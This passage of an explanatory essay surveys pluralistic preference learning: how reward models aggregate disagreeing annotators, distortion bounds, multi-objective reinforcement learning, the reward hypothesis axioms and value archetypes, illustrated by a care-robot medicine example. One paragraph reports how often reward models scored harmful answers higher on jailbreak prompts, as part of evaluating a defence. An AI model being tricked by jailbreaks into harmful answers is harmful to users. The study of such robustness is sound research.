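Halpern and colleagues say Borda tends to favour broadly acceptable options, which can mean bland ones that few people object to. Shirali and colleagues give a case with three equally large groups of readers. One gets a utility of 4 from long summaries, 1 from medium ones and 0 from short ones. Another has the reverse tastes, and the third gets 1 from medium summaries and 0 from the others. Long and short summaries each have a mean utility of 1.33, against 1 for medium, yet medium wins 50.3 per cent of its comparisons with each and ranks first. A developer who first reduces each pair to its majority vote, a common step, gets a different rule, which Halpern and colleagues identify as Copeland's. It ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win.

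### Learning a distribution of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each option a range of possible rewards instead of one score. In one version the range is a normal distribution with mean $\hat\mu$ and standard deviation $\hat s$, and the probability that $a$ beats $b$ is

$$\Phi\left( \frac{\hat\mu(a) - \hat\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\hat s(a)^2 + \hat s(b)^2}} \right)$$

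where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. A second, categorical version spreads probability over a fixed set of scores. In both, a wide distribution suggests that something hidden affects how people judge the option.

The researchers tested the method on a public dataset of chatbot conversations. Raters had judged which answer was more helpful for half the pairs and which was less harmful for the other half, but the reward model wasn't given the question they had answered. In the version that uses a normal distribution, the visible text explained 0.89 of the variation in reward for the helpfulness half and 0.77 for the harmlessness half. This share fell to 0.53 for the combined data, so the method had detected the missing information.

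The learned spread also helped with safety. The researchers tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data gave the higher score to the harmful answer for 25.1 per cent of them. The categorical model did so for 32.1 per cent when it scored each answer by the mean of its distribution, but for only 13.4 per cent when it used the bottom 1 per cent instead. With that second method, its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2 per cent, against 68.2 for the ordinary model.

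This method detects disagreement well, but it doesn't recover the mean. In the X and Y case, the normal version still gives X the higher mean because X won 60 per cent of the labels. The two variances appear only as a sum, so one can't tell from a single pair which option people disagree about. Scoring by the bottom 1 per cent also gives a tiny group a near-veto, which makes sense for dangerous chatbot answers but much less sense for the volume of a reminder.

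More recently, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proved that comparisons alone can't determine the mean and spread of the normal model, because multiplying both by the same number leaves every predicted choice unchanged. This rescaling doesn't change the order of the options, but it matters once a developer trades reward off against something else. The paper's solution is to also collect labels on whether a single response meets a fixed standard. Two such standards are enough to determine both the mean and the spread.

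### What a developer needs to know about the annotators

Shirali and colleagues asked how much information about the annotators direct alignment needs to do better than Borda. Direct alignment skips the reward model and fits a language model's policy to the labels. In the most widely used method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), the policy implies a reward for each response, which is higher the more training has raised that response's probability. With enough data this implied reward also follows the Borda count, so dropping the reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

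They target the mean reward over types of user, partly because comparisons don't fix the zero point of each type's rewards. Adding 10 to all of one type's rewards doesn't affect how the mean ranks the options, but it can change which option is best for the worst-off type. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the types' rewards avoid this problem. This counts against training directly for the worst-off group from comparisons alone, unless something else fixes the zero points.

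With anonymous labels, no method can always learn the ranking by mean reward, even from unlimited data. Linking just two labels to the same unnamed person already helps, because it lets a developer estimate how much people differ. If $\Delta_u$ is the difference in reward between two responses for a user of type $u$, and $\bar\Delta$ is its mean, then the share of people who prefer the first response is approximately

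$$\sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta_u)$$

Ordinary DPO in effect uses only the first term. The correction adds the second, which makes the result better but still not exact.

An exact method is possible if a member of every type labels every pair. The trick is to look only at unanimous panels. Under the Bradley-Terry model the odds that all types choose the first response rather than all choosing the second are

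$$\frac{\prod_u \sigma(\Delta_u)}{\prod_u \sigma(-\Delta_u)} = \exp\Big(\sum_u \Delta_u\Big)$$

so the logarithm of the odds, divided by the number of types, is exactly the mean difference in reward. For the reminder example, take five equally common types, three that gain 1 from speech and two that lose 5. The sum is −7, and a fifth of that is the correct −1.4. But all five agree on only about 1.9 per cent of occasions, so the method throws away the other 98 per cent of the data.

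Shirali and colleagues prove that direct alignment cannot avoid this waste. With more than three types, any loss function of the kind they consider must ignore every pair on which the types disagree if it is to find the best policy reliably. They call this a tension between consistency, meaning that the method reaches the right answer given enough data, and sample efficiency.

In a test with the language model Llama-3-8B and three invented types of people, who liked long, short or medium texts, the exact loss raised agreement with the true mean reward from 67.4 to 71.7 per cent for DPO, and from 89.6 to 93.9 per cent for a reward model. The researchers drew simulated answers for each pair until the three types agreed, so the gain doesn't account for the cost of collecting the extra labels from real people. They suggest it would be more practical to train a reward model for each type and average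 the scores. This uses all the data, but it needs enough labels from each type and more training and storage.

Repeated questions are another source of information. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, show that if the smallest gap in mean utility between two options is $\Delta$, the number of times each person must judge the same pair has to grow only in proportion to $\log(1/\Delta)$, whereas a naive method needs growth of at least order $1/\Delta^2$. Even the smaller number may be hard to get. They cite a dataset from LM Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers, with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three each on average. Their proof also treats repeated answers as independent, but a person who remembers their earlier answer will probably just repeat it, and then the repetition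 gives no information about how strong their preference is.

How quickly people answer may supply some of the missing information. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a psychological model of decisions in which strong preferences tend to produce quick answers. It proves that response times make it possible to recover the population's average preference, even when each person is anonymous and answers only once. Response times would be easy to collect, although an elderly user may be slow for reasons unrelated to doubt.

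Researchers can also ask people how much they care. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) collected willingness to pay and reports 56 per cent less error in estimated reward differences than with ordinary comparisons. Money is a flawed common unit here because a rich household can offer more to avoid a small annoyance than a poor one can offer to protect its privacy.

### How much welfare the method can lose

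The reminder example uses invented numbers, so it can't show how bad the loss might get in general. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the highest mean utility any policy could achieve to the mean utility of the policy a method learns. A distortion of 2 means that a method can end up with half the achievable mean utility. In their model, utilities run from 0 to 1, and each person's choices follow their own Bradley-Terry model, with a parameter $\beta$ for how reliably they choose what they prefer.

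Their first result is a limit on every method. If each person gives one comparison, then with enough options no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

In the proof, a small minority gets a utility of 1 from one special option and 0 from the rest. The majority gets 0 from the special option and a tiny utility from each of the others. With the right group sizes, every option wins half its comparisons, so the special option can't be identified from the labels, even though its mean utility is $D(\beta)$ times that of the others.

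With a single reward model and no restriction on the resulting policy, distortion is provably at most $D(\beta)^2$. For large $\beta$, it can be about $\beta$, twice the unavoidable amount.

| $\beta$ | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Unavoidable distortion, $D(\beta)$ | Upper bound for one reward model, $D(\beta)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
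| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Nash learning from human feedback achieves $D(\beta)$. It uses no reward model and searches for a policy, often a random mixture of options, that no rival policy would beat in more than half of comparisons. The randomness is a drawback in a home for the same reasons that distributional pluralism fits poorly there.

The bounds for a single reward get much worse when training must keep the policy close to a starting model, as is usual for chatbots. Distortion can then grow exponentially with $\beta$, or without limit if the options in a pair are not drawn independently. This happens because one set of rewards can't fit every comparison when people disagree, so the fit is accurate for common pairs and poor for rare ones. If the restriction leaves only two realistic options, and people rarely compared them, the choice between them depends on the least reliable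 part of the reward.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a later paper that shares Haghtalab as an author, found this alarming result to be less general than it sounds. They limit how extreme the rewards can be and trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the source of the compared responses and the starting model. With $B$ as a bound on the logarithm of that mismatch, distortion in a typical setting grows roughly as $\beta B$. With no mismatch it grows in proportion to $\beta$, which is the best possible up to a constant. For a robot, the practical advice would be to show people clips of what the starting policy actually does. (These theorems concern a single choice in one state, and nobody should assume that they carry over unchanged to long trajectories.)

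A policy that does well on average can still serve some groups poorly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a method for learning a single policy that can treat people differently according to their groups. With enough data, it guarantees $D(\beta)$ for every group at once, even if the groups overlap. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. The method requires each person's group memberships, both in training and in use. The test also involved tastes in coffee, which are very different from a conflict between safety and privacy.

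### When one reward is good enough

Pooling helps when labels are scarce. If a developer has 600 answers to the question about spoken reminders and the true split is 60 to 40, the estimate has a standard error of 2 percentage points. If the answers are divided evenly among ten groups, the error within each group is over 6 points, enough to make a clear majority look like a tie fairly often. Brodkey and colleagues point out that $K$ overlapping groups can produce up to $2^K$ combinations of membership, so there would soon be too little data to train a separate policy for each. Pooled labels give a biased estimate of what is best on average, but with little data a small bias may do less harm than a lot of noise.

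A single reward is also easier to check. A care agency could write down fifty situations, see whether the reward model scores calling or waiting higher in each, and correct any scores that look wrong. With ten reward models, it would need to do this ten times and also check that the robot uses the right model for each person.

The harm from pooling depends on the disagreement. If the people who mind spoken reminders still lose 5 and everyone else gains 1, the majority's choice is also better on average as long as fewer than one in six people object. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a more general version. If hidden context shifts people's utilities independently and in the same way for every option, and the shifts are reasonably well behaved, the learned ranking matches the ranking by mean utility. Slips and passing moods fit these conditions fairly well, but privacy doesn't, because it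 matters a great deal for the spoken reminder and hardly at all for the message on the screen.

Giving intense preferences less weight can also be useful. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count gives them less weight than mean utility does, and that catering to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous. The lower weight hurt the students who needed the grants, but it might help a household with one fanatical member.

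Halpern and colleagues report that single rewards have worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree, and the general-audience summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that diverse preferences alone don't usually make the method fail. One pooled reward seems the sensible default for judging whether a robot arm has dropped a cup. A developer deciding whether a robot should announce someone's medicine in front of guests should at least collect two answers from each person, recorded as coming from the same person, before trusting the majority.

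## A reward with one component for each value

Knowing more about the annotators improves the estimate of the average reward, but the robot still gets a single number, in which a gain in safety and a loss of autonomy can cancel out. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the values separate for longer. The designer replaces the scalar reward in the Markov decision process with a vector that has one component for each value. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) defines the reward function as $\mathbf{R}: S \times A \times S \to \mathbb{R}^d$, which produces $d$ numbers for every transition. The return is still a discounted sum, but it is now a vector $\mathbf{v}$.

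For the care robot, $d$ is 2. The scores in the medicine example can serve as returns, with safety listed first. Reminding the woman once and leaving (A) gives (1, 9), calling the daughter immediately (B) gives (9, 1), and continuing to remind the woman and calling the daughter later (C) gives (4, 4).

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. B dominates the option of calling the daughter and also telling a neighbour, which scores (9, 0). Options that nothing dominates are Pareto-optimal and form the Pareto front. A, B and C are all on it, since C beats A on safety and beats B on autonomy. This test needs no weights and no common unit, so even someone who thinks safety and autonomy are incommensurable can accept it. But it leaves the robot with three options, and to choose between them the robot needs a scalarisation, a rule that turns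 each option's vector into one number.

### Why no weights choose the compromise

The usual scalarisation is a weighted sum. It is convenient, because the designer can add up the weighted components at each step and then run any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on the total. Let $w$ be the weight on safety and $1-w$ the weight on autonomy. The three options score

$$A: \; 9 - 8w \qquad B: \; 1 + 8w \qquad C: \; 4$$

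The scores of A and B add up to 10 whatever $w$ is, so the better of them always gets at least 5 and beats C. No weight from 0 to 1 makes the robot compromise.

On a graph of safety against autonomy, the straight line from A to B passes through (5, 5), and C lies below that line. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes options like C as lying in a concave region of the Pareto front, where no linear weighting favours them.

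A maximin rule, which scores each option by the lower of its two values, does choose C, because A and B score 1 and C scores 4. This is the egalitarian welfare rule applied to one person's values instead of to several people. But its choice depends heavily on the units. If the designer had marked safety out of 100 and autonomy out of 10, A would be (10, 9) and would win. A weighted sum can be corrected for a change of units by changing the weights, but maximin has no weights, so someone has to decide in advance that a 4 for safety is as bad as a 4 for autonomy.

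### A coin toss between safety and autonomy

Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin whenever the woman refuses her medicine, and does A on heads and B on tails. Its average return is (5, 5), which is better than C on both values. Yet on any given evening she gets (1, 9) or (9, 1), and the worse value is always 1. Whether the coin toss beats C depends on whether the designer averages before or after applying the maximin rule $u$:

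$$u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{v}]) = \min(5, 5) = 5 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{v})] = \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 1 = 1$$

C gives 4 either way. The left-hand quantity is the utility of expected returns, and the right-hand one is the expected utility of returns. The two are equal when the rule is a weighted sum, so the distinction never comes up in ordinary reinforcement learning, but with a non-linear rule, maximising one can lead to different behaviour from maximising the other.

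The utility of expected returns makes sense where only long-run averages matter, as with a robot's electricity use. But the woman experiences each evening separately, and an average of 5 for autonomy is little comfort on a night when the robot has phoned her daughter against her wishes. The expected utility of returns therefore seems the better criterion for her.

The length of time that a return covers also matters. Over two evenings, doing A and then B gives a guaranteed total of (10, 10), while doing C twice gives (8, 8). A maximin robot that judged the two evenings together would alternate between A and B, so its state must record what it did last night. Vamplew and colleagues stress that a non-linear rule has to apply to the accumulated return and not to each step's reward. In this example, applying maximin to each night and adding the results would reverse the ranking, since alternation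 would score $1 + 1 = 2$ and C would score $4 + 4 = 8$.

### Thresholds, strict priorities and soft maximin

A lexicographic order ranks the values by importance and uses each one only to break ties on the values above it. With safety first, the robot chooses B, and would do so even if B's autonomy score were −1,000. A threshold is less extreme. The robot maximises autonomy among the options that meet a minimum safety score. If the minimum is 4, B and C qualify and the robot chooses C. If it is 5, only B qualifies. A care agency could state and defend such a minimum more easily than a weight.

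If the minimum applies only to average safety, a robot can again score better by choosing at random. A robot that randomly calls the daughter after three in every eight refusals, and otherwise leaves after one reminder, has an average safety of 4 and an average autonomy of 6. It scores higher than C because it takes the full risk of a missed dose on most evenings.

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, point out that designers may not know the right threshold in advance, and that people's concern for a value may fade gradually instead of stopping at a line. They also see a problem with strict maximin. If a system has dozens of objectives, almost any action makes one of them worse, so the system will usually do nothing. Their alternative passes each objective's score $x$ through a curve and adds up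 the results. The most successful curve has two parts:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(cx + 1) & \text{if } x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-cx} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is a scaling factor. Losses count for much more than gains, and each further gain counts for less. With $c = 1$, A and B each total $\ln 2 + \ln 10 = 3.00$ and C totals $2 \ln 5 = 3.22$, so C scores highest. But another of their curves, $1 - e^{-cx} + cx$, gives A and B 11.63 each and C 9.96. Both curves penalise losses heavily, but they differ in how much a large gain on one value can make up for a poor score on another, so choosing a curve is a value judgement, much like choosing a weight.

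Smith and colleagues compared their curves with a thresholded method in four small grid worlds. In one of them, the agent can reach its goal in 10 moves by a corridor, in 6 by going through doors and leaving them open, or in 8 by going through the doors and closing them. The designers want it to close the doors. Agents using the two-part curve learned faster than those using the thresholded method. The researchers also multiplied one reward or the other by factors from 0.01 to 100, which was a sensible check because non-linear rules are sensitive to units. The agents applied the curves to their estimates of each action's expected return, so the experiments used the utility of expected returns, which can favour a coin toss.

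### Is a scalar reward enough?

In "Reward is Enough", Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that all the abilities we associate with intelligence serve to maximise reward. Vamplew and colleagues replied in their 2021 paper, quoting Silver and colleagues as saying that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. Silver and colleagues regarded multi-objective learning as a specialised case and expected solutions to such cases not to generalise.

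Vamplew and colleagues reply that a method for vector rewards also covers scalar rewards, since a scalar is a vector with one component, but the converse is false. Weighted combinations miss the concave parts of the Pareto front, and no scalar can represent a lexicographic order. An agent that has observed only the total also has no basis for adapting when people's priorities change. They also argue from biology that animals have many separate drives, even though evolution may select only for reproduction. Pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days, so they doubt that one signal could carry both.

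The biological argument shows that separate signals are useful, but not that a scalar reward is inadequate. The argument about weights is correct, but it rules out only fixed weighted sums. A different scalar reward can produce the compromise, C. The designer can give the robot a single reward at the end of the evening, equal to the lower of its two totals. C then gets 4 and A and B each get 1, so ordinary reinforcement learning will find C, provided that the state includes a running total for each value.

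### What the reward hypothesis assumes

Some goals are beyond any scalar reward, and Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which. The reward hypothesis, due to Richard Sutton, is that maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward captures everything we mean by goals and purposes. Bowling and colleagues describe a goal as a preference relation over probability distributions of histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. They prove that a reward which depends only on the latest step can represent such a goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

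- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
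- Temporal $\gamma$-indifference: putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$, from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

Completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity are the classic axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee a utility function whose expected value ranks all prospects. Temporal $\gamma$-indifference makes that function build up step by step, as a reward plus a discounted remainder:

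$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h)$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history $h$ with the step $t$ placed in front.

The medicine example can violate four of the five axioms. If a nurse can't rank A against B and doesn't think they are equally good, the nurse's preferences violate completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals without incomparable or incommensurable values.

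Applying maximin to average returns violates independence, as the coin toss shows. A and B each score 1, so independence requires an equal chance of A or B to be as good as B for certain, but the coin toss scores 5. Setting a minimum for average safety also violates independence. If the minimum is 4, B is better than A because A fails to meet it. Mixing each option equally with B leaves B unchanged but turns A into the coin toss, (5, 5), which meets the minimum and beats B on autonomy, so the preference reverses. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar reversal for constrained Markov decision processes, in which an agent maximises one reward while keeping the average of another above a limit.

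Lexicographic order violates continuity. If safety, the first number in each pair, takes priority, then any chance of (1, 9) makes a gamble between (9, 9) and (1, 9) worse than a certain (9, 1), because average safety falls below 9. With no chance of (1, 9), the gamble is better. Continuity requires a probability at which the two options are equally good, and here there is none. Bowling and colleagues credit the mathematician Melvin Hausner with showing, in 1953, that dropping continuity leads to utilities with several dimensions.

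If someone wants the robot to alternate between A and B, their preferences violate temporal $\gamma$-indifference, because what the robot does tonight reverses which action they prefer for tomorrow. This violation is the easiest to repair, because the designer only has to add the previous night's action to the state.

Completeness is the serious difficulty for a pluralist. Few patients care about average outcomes in a way that violates independence, and hardly anyone wants a strictly lexicographic robot, which would phone the daughter to avoid a one-in-a-million risk. But the nurse may be right not to rank A and B, and even a reward vector doesn't preserve her judgement once someone has chosen a scalarisation, because the scalarisation ranks every pair.

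*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) restates the theorem and highlights the assumptions that connect rewards with preferences. One that matters for privacy is Bowling and colleagues' assumption that two policies are equally good if they produce the same histories. On that assumption, if the woman always locks her diary away, a robot that would read it if she left it open is as good as one that never would, even though she might reasonably not want the first robot in her house.

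### Values that discount the future differently

The medicine example treats each evening's scores as given, but health and peace of mind play out at different speeds. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows what can go wrong with an agent that can work or play at each step. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding up the two discounted returns gives:

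| Plan | Total |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. Today, play is worth 0.5 and work is worth 0.3. Seen from today, working tomorrow is worth $0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$ and playing tomorrow is worth $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. But an agent that recalculates tomorrow will again value play at 0.5 and work at 0.3. If it recalculates every day, it keeps putting off work and ends up following the worst plan in the table.

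For the care robot, play could stand for leaving the woman in peace tonight, and work for persuading her to take a drug that protects her over the coming months. Each night, the robot would leave her in peace and plan to persuade her the next day.

Pitis proves that the problem is general. He requires that each objective and the combination satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that preferences about tomorrow's outcomes be the same today as tomorrow, and that the combination be indifferent between two options whenever every objective is. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the combination is a weighted sum with fixed weights. That sum stays consistent from one step to the next only if it has the same discount factor as every objective with a non-zero weight, so objectives with different discount factors cannot be combined this way.

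He avoids this by letting the reward depend on the past, which adds one parameter to the state for each objective. In the example, the agent would keep to its plan if it remembered that play's weight has already halved while work's has fallen by only a tenth. Most multi-objective methods avoid the issue by giving every component the same $\gamma$, but this misrepresents at least one person whenever people care about different horizons.

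### Writing the components by hand

The direct way to supply a reward for each value is to write it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues summarise work by Rodríguez-Soto and colleagues, who built a reinforcement-learning agent that pursues its own goal while following an ordered set of values and respecting norms. Rewards express the goal, the values and the norms. In this kind of ethical embedding, the designer adds an ethical component to the ordinary reward and weights it heavily enough that only ethical behaviour is optimal.

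Suppose ignoring a missed dose saves the robot 2 units of battery charge but lowers its ethical score by 1 unit. Any ethical weight above 2 makes reporting the dose the better choice. If reporting improves the expected ethical score by only 0.1, the weight has to exceed 20. As long as the robot chooses from a finite list of policies, some weight is large enough, so a weighted sum can reproduce a strict priority within one fixed problem. That weight may be too small if the robot moves to another home. The method suits a conflict between ethics and convenience, but when safety and autonomy are both ethical components, the designer still has to weigh them against each other.

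### Learning the components and one person's weights

Rewards are easy to get wrong when written by hand, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn them in two stages. They first learn the grounding, a reward function for each value, from experts who compare pairs of trajectories on that value alone. Then they learn a person's value system, the weights on those rewards, from that person's behavior.

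Unlike the comparisons that train an ordinary reward model, the expert comparisons must record the size of each difference as well as its direction, because a weighted sum depends on both. The experts therefore give a number $y$ between 0 and 1 for how much better one trajectory is than another on a given value. The Bradley-Terry formula links $y$ to the two trajectories' scores, but here $y$ measures the strength of the preference rather than the chance of a trajectory being chosen. For example, an answer of 0.73 means the scores differ by 1. If experts can't be that precise, they can rate each trajectory on a simple scale, and the program can compute $y$ from the ratings.

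Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that, if a chain of comparisons links all the trajectories and training fully succeeds, the learned scores equal the true ones plus a constant. The constant doesn't affect which option a weighted sum picks, but it can change which one maximin picks. Adding 5 to every safety score in the medicine example turns A into (6, 9) and C into (9, 4), and maximin then picks A. Anyone who wants the robot to compromise therefore has to set a zero point for each value some other way. However, if a reward is linear in $p$ known features, comparing $p + 1$ well-chosen trajectories with each other determines it exactly.

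They learn the weights with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain a person's behaviour. The algorithm starts with some weights, computes the policy that follows from them, and counts how often that policy takes each action in each state. It then adjusts the weights until these counts match the person's. Behaviour alone would be a poor source for the grounding, because someone who always picks the safest of three options reveals nothing about how the other two compare.

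The researchers tested both stages in simulation. In the firefighter task, which has 400 states and five actions, an agent deals with a fire in a high-rise building. The two values are professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving people at all costs. Evacuating occupants scores 1 for proximity while anyone is left inside, but its score for professionalism drops by 0.2 with each step up in the fire's intensity. The program learned the grounding from 10,000 compared pairs. With that grounding and the true weights, it correctly predicted at least 98.7 per cent of preferences between random trajectories.

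It then estimated the weights of six simulated firefighters, ranging from one who cared only about proximity to one who cared only about professionalism. Every learned weight was within 0.002 of the true one, and the complete learned value systems predicted at least 99.2 per cent of preferences.

The route-choice task uses 714 road segments from a map of Shanghai and three values: sustainability (fuel), comfort, and efficiency (travel time). The learned policies matched the drivers' policies exactly, but several of the learned weights were wrong. For a driver with weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, the learned weights were 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. These predicted 95 per cent of preferences, the lowest figure in the test. Fast roads also tend to save fuel, so a driver who wants to save time takes much the same routes as one who also cares a little about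 sustainability.

The mistake would matter if the two values no longer led to the same behaviour. If the driver changed to an electric car, the program would wrongly predict some willingness to drive more slowly for the sake of sustainability. A home robot could make a similar mistake. If calling the daughter makes the woman both safer and less lonely, the robot can't infer from her behaviour which of the two she wants, and if it guesses wrong, it may phone on a night when the daughter is already visiting.

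These results are good, but the conditions were favourable. The simulated agents were built to follow weighted sums, so the central assumption was true. The program also had the agents' full policies, whereas a real robot would have only a sample of someone's behaviour. Suppose the woman consistently wants C, which no weights make the best option. If the learner models her as choosing options in proportion to the exponential of their weighted scores, with weights that sum to one, then even the best fit gives C a probability of only 16 per cent. The robot would infer that she cares about both values equally and makes a lot of mistakes.

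Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that linear weights can't express every value system. A neural network could replace the weighted sum, but people could no longer inspect the robot's estimate of what they value. The researchers suggest keeping the weights and letting them vary with context, for example by giving sustainability more weight in densely populated areas. They leave for future work the problem of learning value systems for a whole society of agents in sequential tasks.

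### Choosing a policy after training

A robot doesn't need to know someone's weights before training. In multi-policy learning, the algorithm produces a set of policies for different trade-offs, and somebody picks one later. If the woman's priorities change, the robot can switch policies immediately without retraining. Vamplew and colleagues caution that most algorithms are efficient only for a small number of objectives, and that most research uses two to four. A reward with one component for each value in Schwartz's theory of basic values would need ten.

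If training covers only weighted sums, the designer's set for the medicine example contains A and B but not the compromise, C, and no later adjustment will produce C.

Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Alignment*, propose that the robot should do the choosing itself, from people's reactions. It starts with a default policy, or with the one that suited this user last time. After acting, it observes the user's face and tone of voice, estimates which value it has neglected, and selects another policy. In an earlier system by some of the same researchers, the agent also apologised when it detected displeasure. The 2024 paper gives an example of a rule for updating the preference for value $i$:

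$$\Delta_i = \alpha_i\, \hat{\zeta}\, (R_i^{\text{observed}} - R_i^{\text{ideal}}) - \tau_i$$

Here $\hat{\zeta}$ is the user's reaction on a standardised scale, with 0 as average, $\alpha_i$ sets the step size and $\tau_i$ is a threshold for acting on the signal. Suppose the robot has called the daughter, which scored 1 for autonomy where the ideal was 6, and the woman is clearly annoyed, with $\hat{\zeta} = -1$. With $\alpha_i = 0.1$ and $\tau_i = 0.1$, the preference for autonomy rises by $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$. However, the formula as written would lower every preference by $\tau_i$ after an average reaction, so a working version would have to treat the threshold as a cut-off.

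If the robot knows each policy's return vector, it can rank all the policies again using the new preferences. Otherwise it can move to a neighbouring policy on the Pareto front. Small steps may feel steadier to the user, but they are slow to correct a default that was badly wrong.

The proposal is a framework without experiments, and it depends on the robot reading faces correctly. A grimace may be a reaction to the phone call or to the taste of the pill, and the robot has to attribute it to the right value. Harland and colleagues also accept that the robot can correct itself only after it has done something unwelcome, and they suggest adding explanations and some form of repair. Correction afterwards is tolerable if a reminder was too loud, but the default policy has to be acceptable from the first evening if a mistake could mean an unwanted phone call or a missed dose of heart medicine.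 The robot would also adjust to the reactions of whoever is in the room, usually the mother and seldom the daughter.

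## What a value archetype is

A value archetype is a typical value system that represents many people, with its own reward and often its own policy. Learning a few archetypes is a compromise between learning a separate value system for each person, which would require them to answer more questions than most people will, and learning a single one for everybody, which hides their disagreements. For example, a care agency could offer one version of its robot for clients who put safety first and another for clients who would rather be left alone.

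"Value archetype" is not an established term. The closest match is "human values archetypes", which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use in *Do LLMs Have Values?* for groups of survey respondents who gave similar answers. Other researchers write about clusters, user types, value profiles, preference prototypes or representative rewards. "Value types" can mislead because the essay *The heterogeneity of human value types* uses it for kinds of value within one person, such as taboos and social norms.

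Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, give a definition exact enough to use, although they call the groups clusters. They describe a society by a shared grounding, a list of $L$ value systems, and a function $\beta$ that assigns each person to one value system on the list. If the reward vector $\mathbf{R}$ expresses the grounding and $W_l$ holds the weights of value system $l$, the reward for that archetype is

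$$R_l(s,a) = W_l \cdot \mathbf{R}(s,a)$$

and person $j$ gets the reward of archetype $\beta(j)$ in place of their own.

They also define two scores for a set of archetypes. Representativeness is 1 minus the share of trajectory pairs that each person ranks differently from their archetype, averaged over everyone. Conciseness is the smallest share of pairs on which any two archetypes disagree. If conciseness is close to 0, two archetypes are nearly duplicates and the designer could drop one.

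Different value systems can produce visibly different behaviour. In *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026), embodied agents with different personas acted differently even when they started from the same internal state. Observers could infer the agents' value preferences better than chance, though that test had only 16 trajectories with three judgements each.

### Average members, hidden types and extremes

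The definition does not specify what makes a value system typical. A typical system could be the average of a group, the probable source of a person's choices, or an extreme that people resemble to different degrees. An example with five invented people shows the difference. Each person's weights on safety and autonomy sum to one, so the weight on safety alone describes their values.

| Person | Weight on safety | Centre of their cluster | Probability of being the safety type, after 20 answers | Share of the safety extreme |
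|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.90 | 0.75 | over 99% | 100% |
| Ben | 0.80 | 0.75 | over 99% | 88% |
| Carla | 0.55 | 0.75 | over 99% | 56% |
| Dev | 0.20 | 0.15 | under 1% | 13% |
| Eva | 0.10 | 0.15 | under 1% | 0% |

A cluster centre is the average of a group's members. The division into two groups with the smallest total squared distance from members to their centres puts Carla with Ana and Ben. Their centre is a weight of 0.75, which none of them has.

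How well do the two centres represent these people in the medicine example? The 0.75 archetype ranks calling the daughter (B) first, continuing to remind (C) second, and leaving after one reminder (A) last. Ana and Ben agree. Carla also puts B first but prefers A to C, by 4.6 to 4. Dev and Eva agree with the 0.15 archetype on every pair. Representativeness is therefore

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{5} \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.93$$

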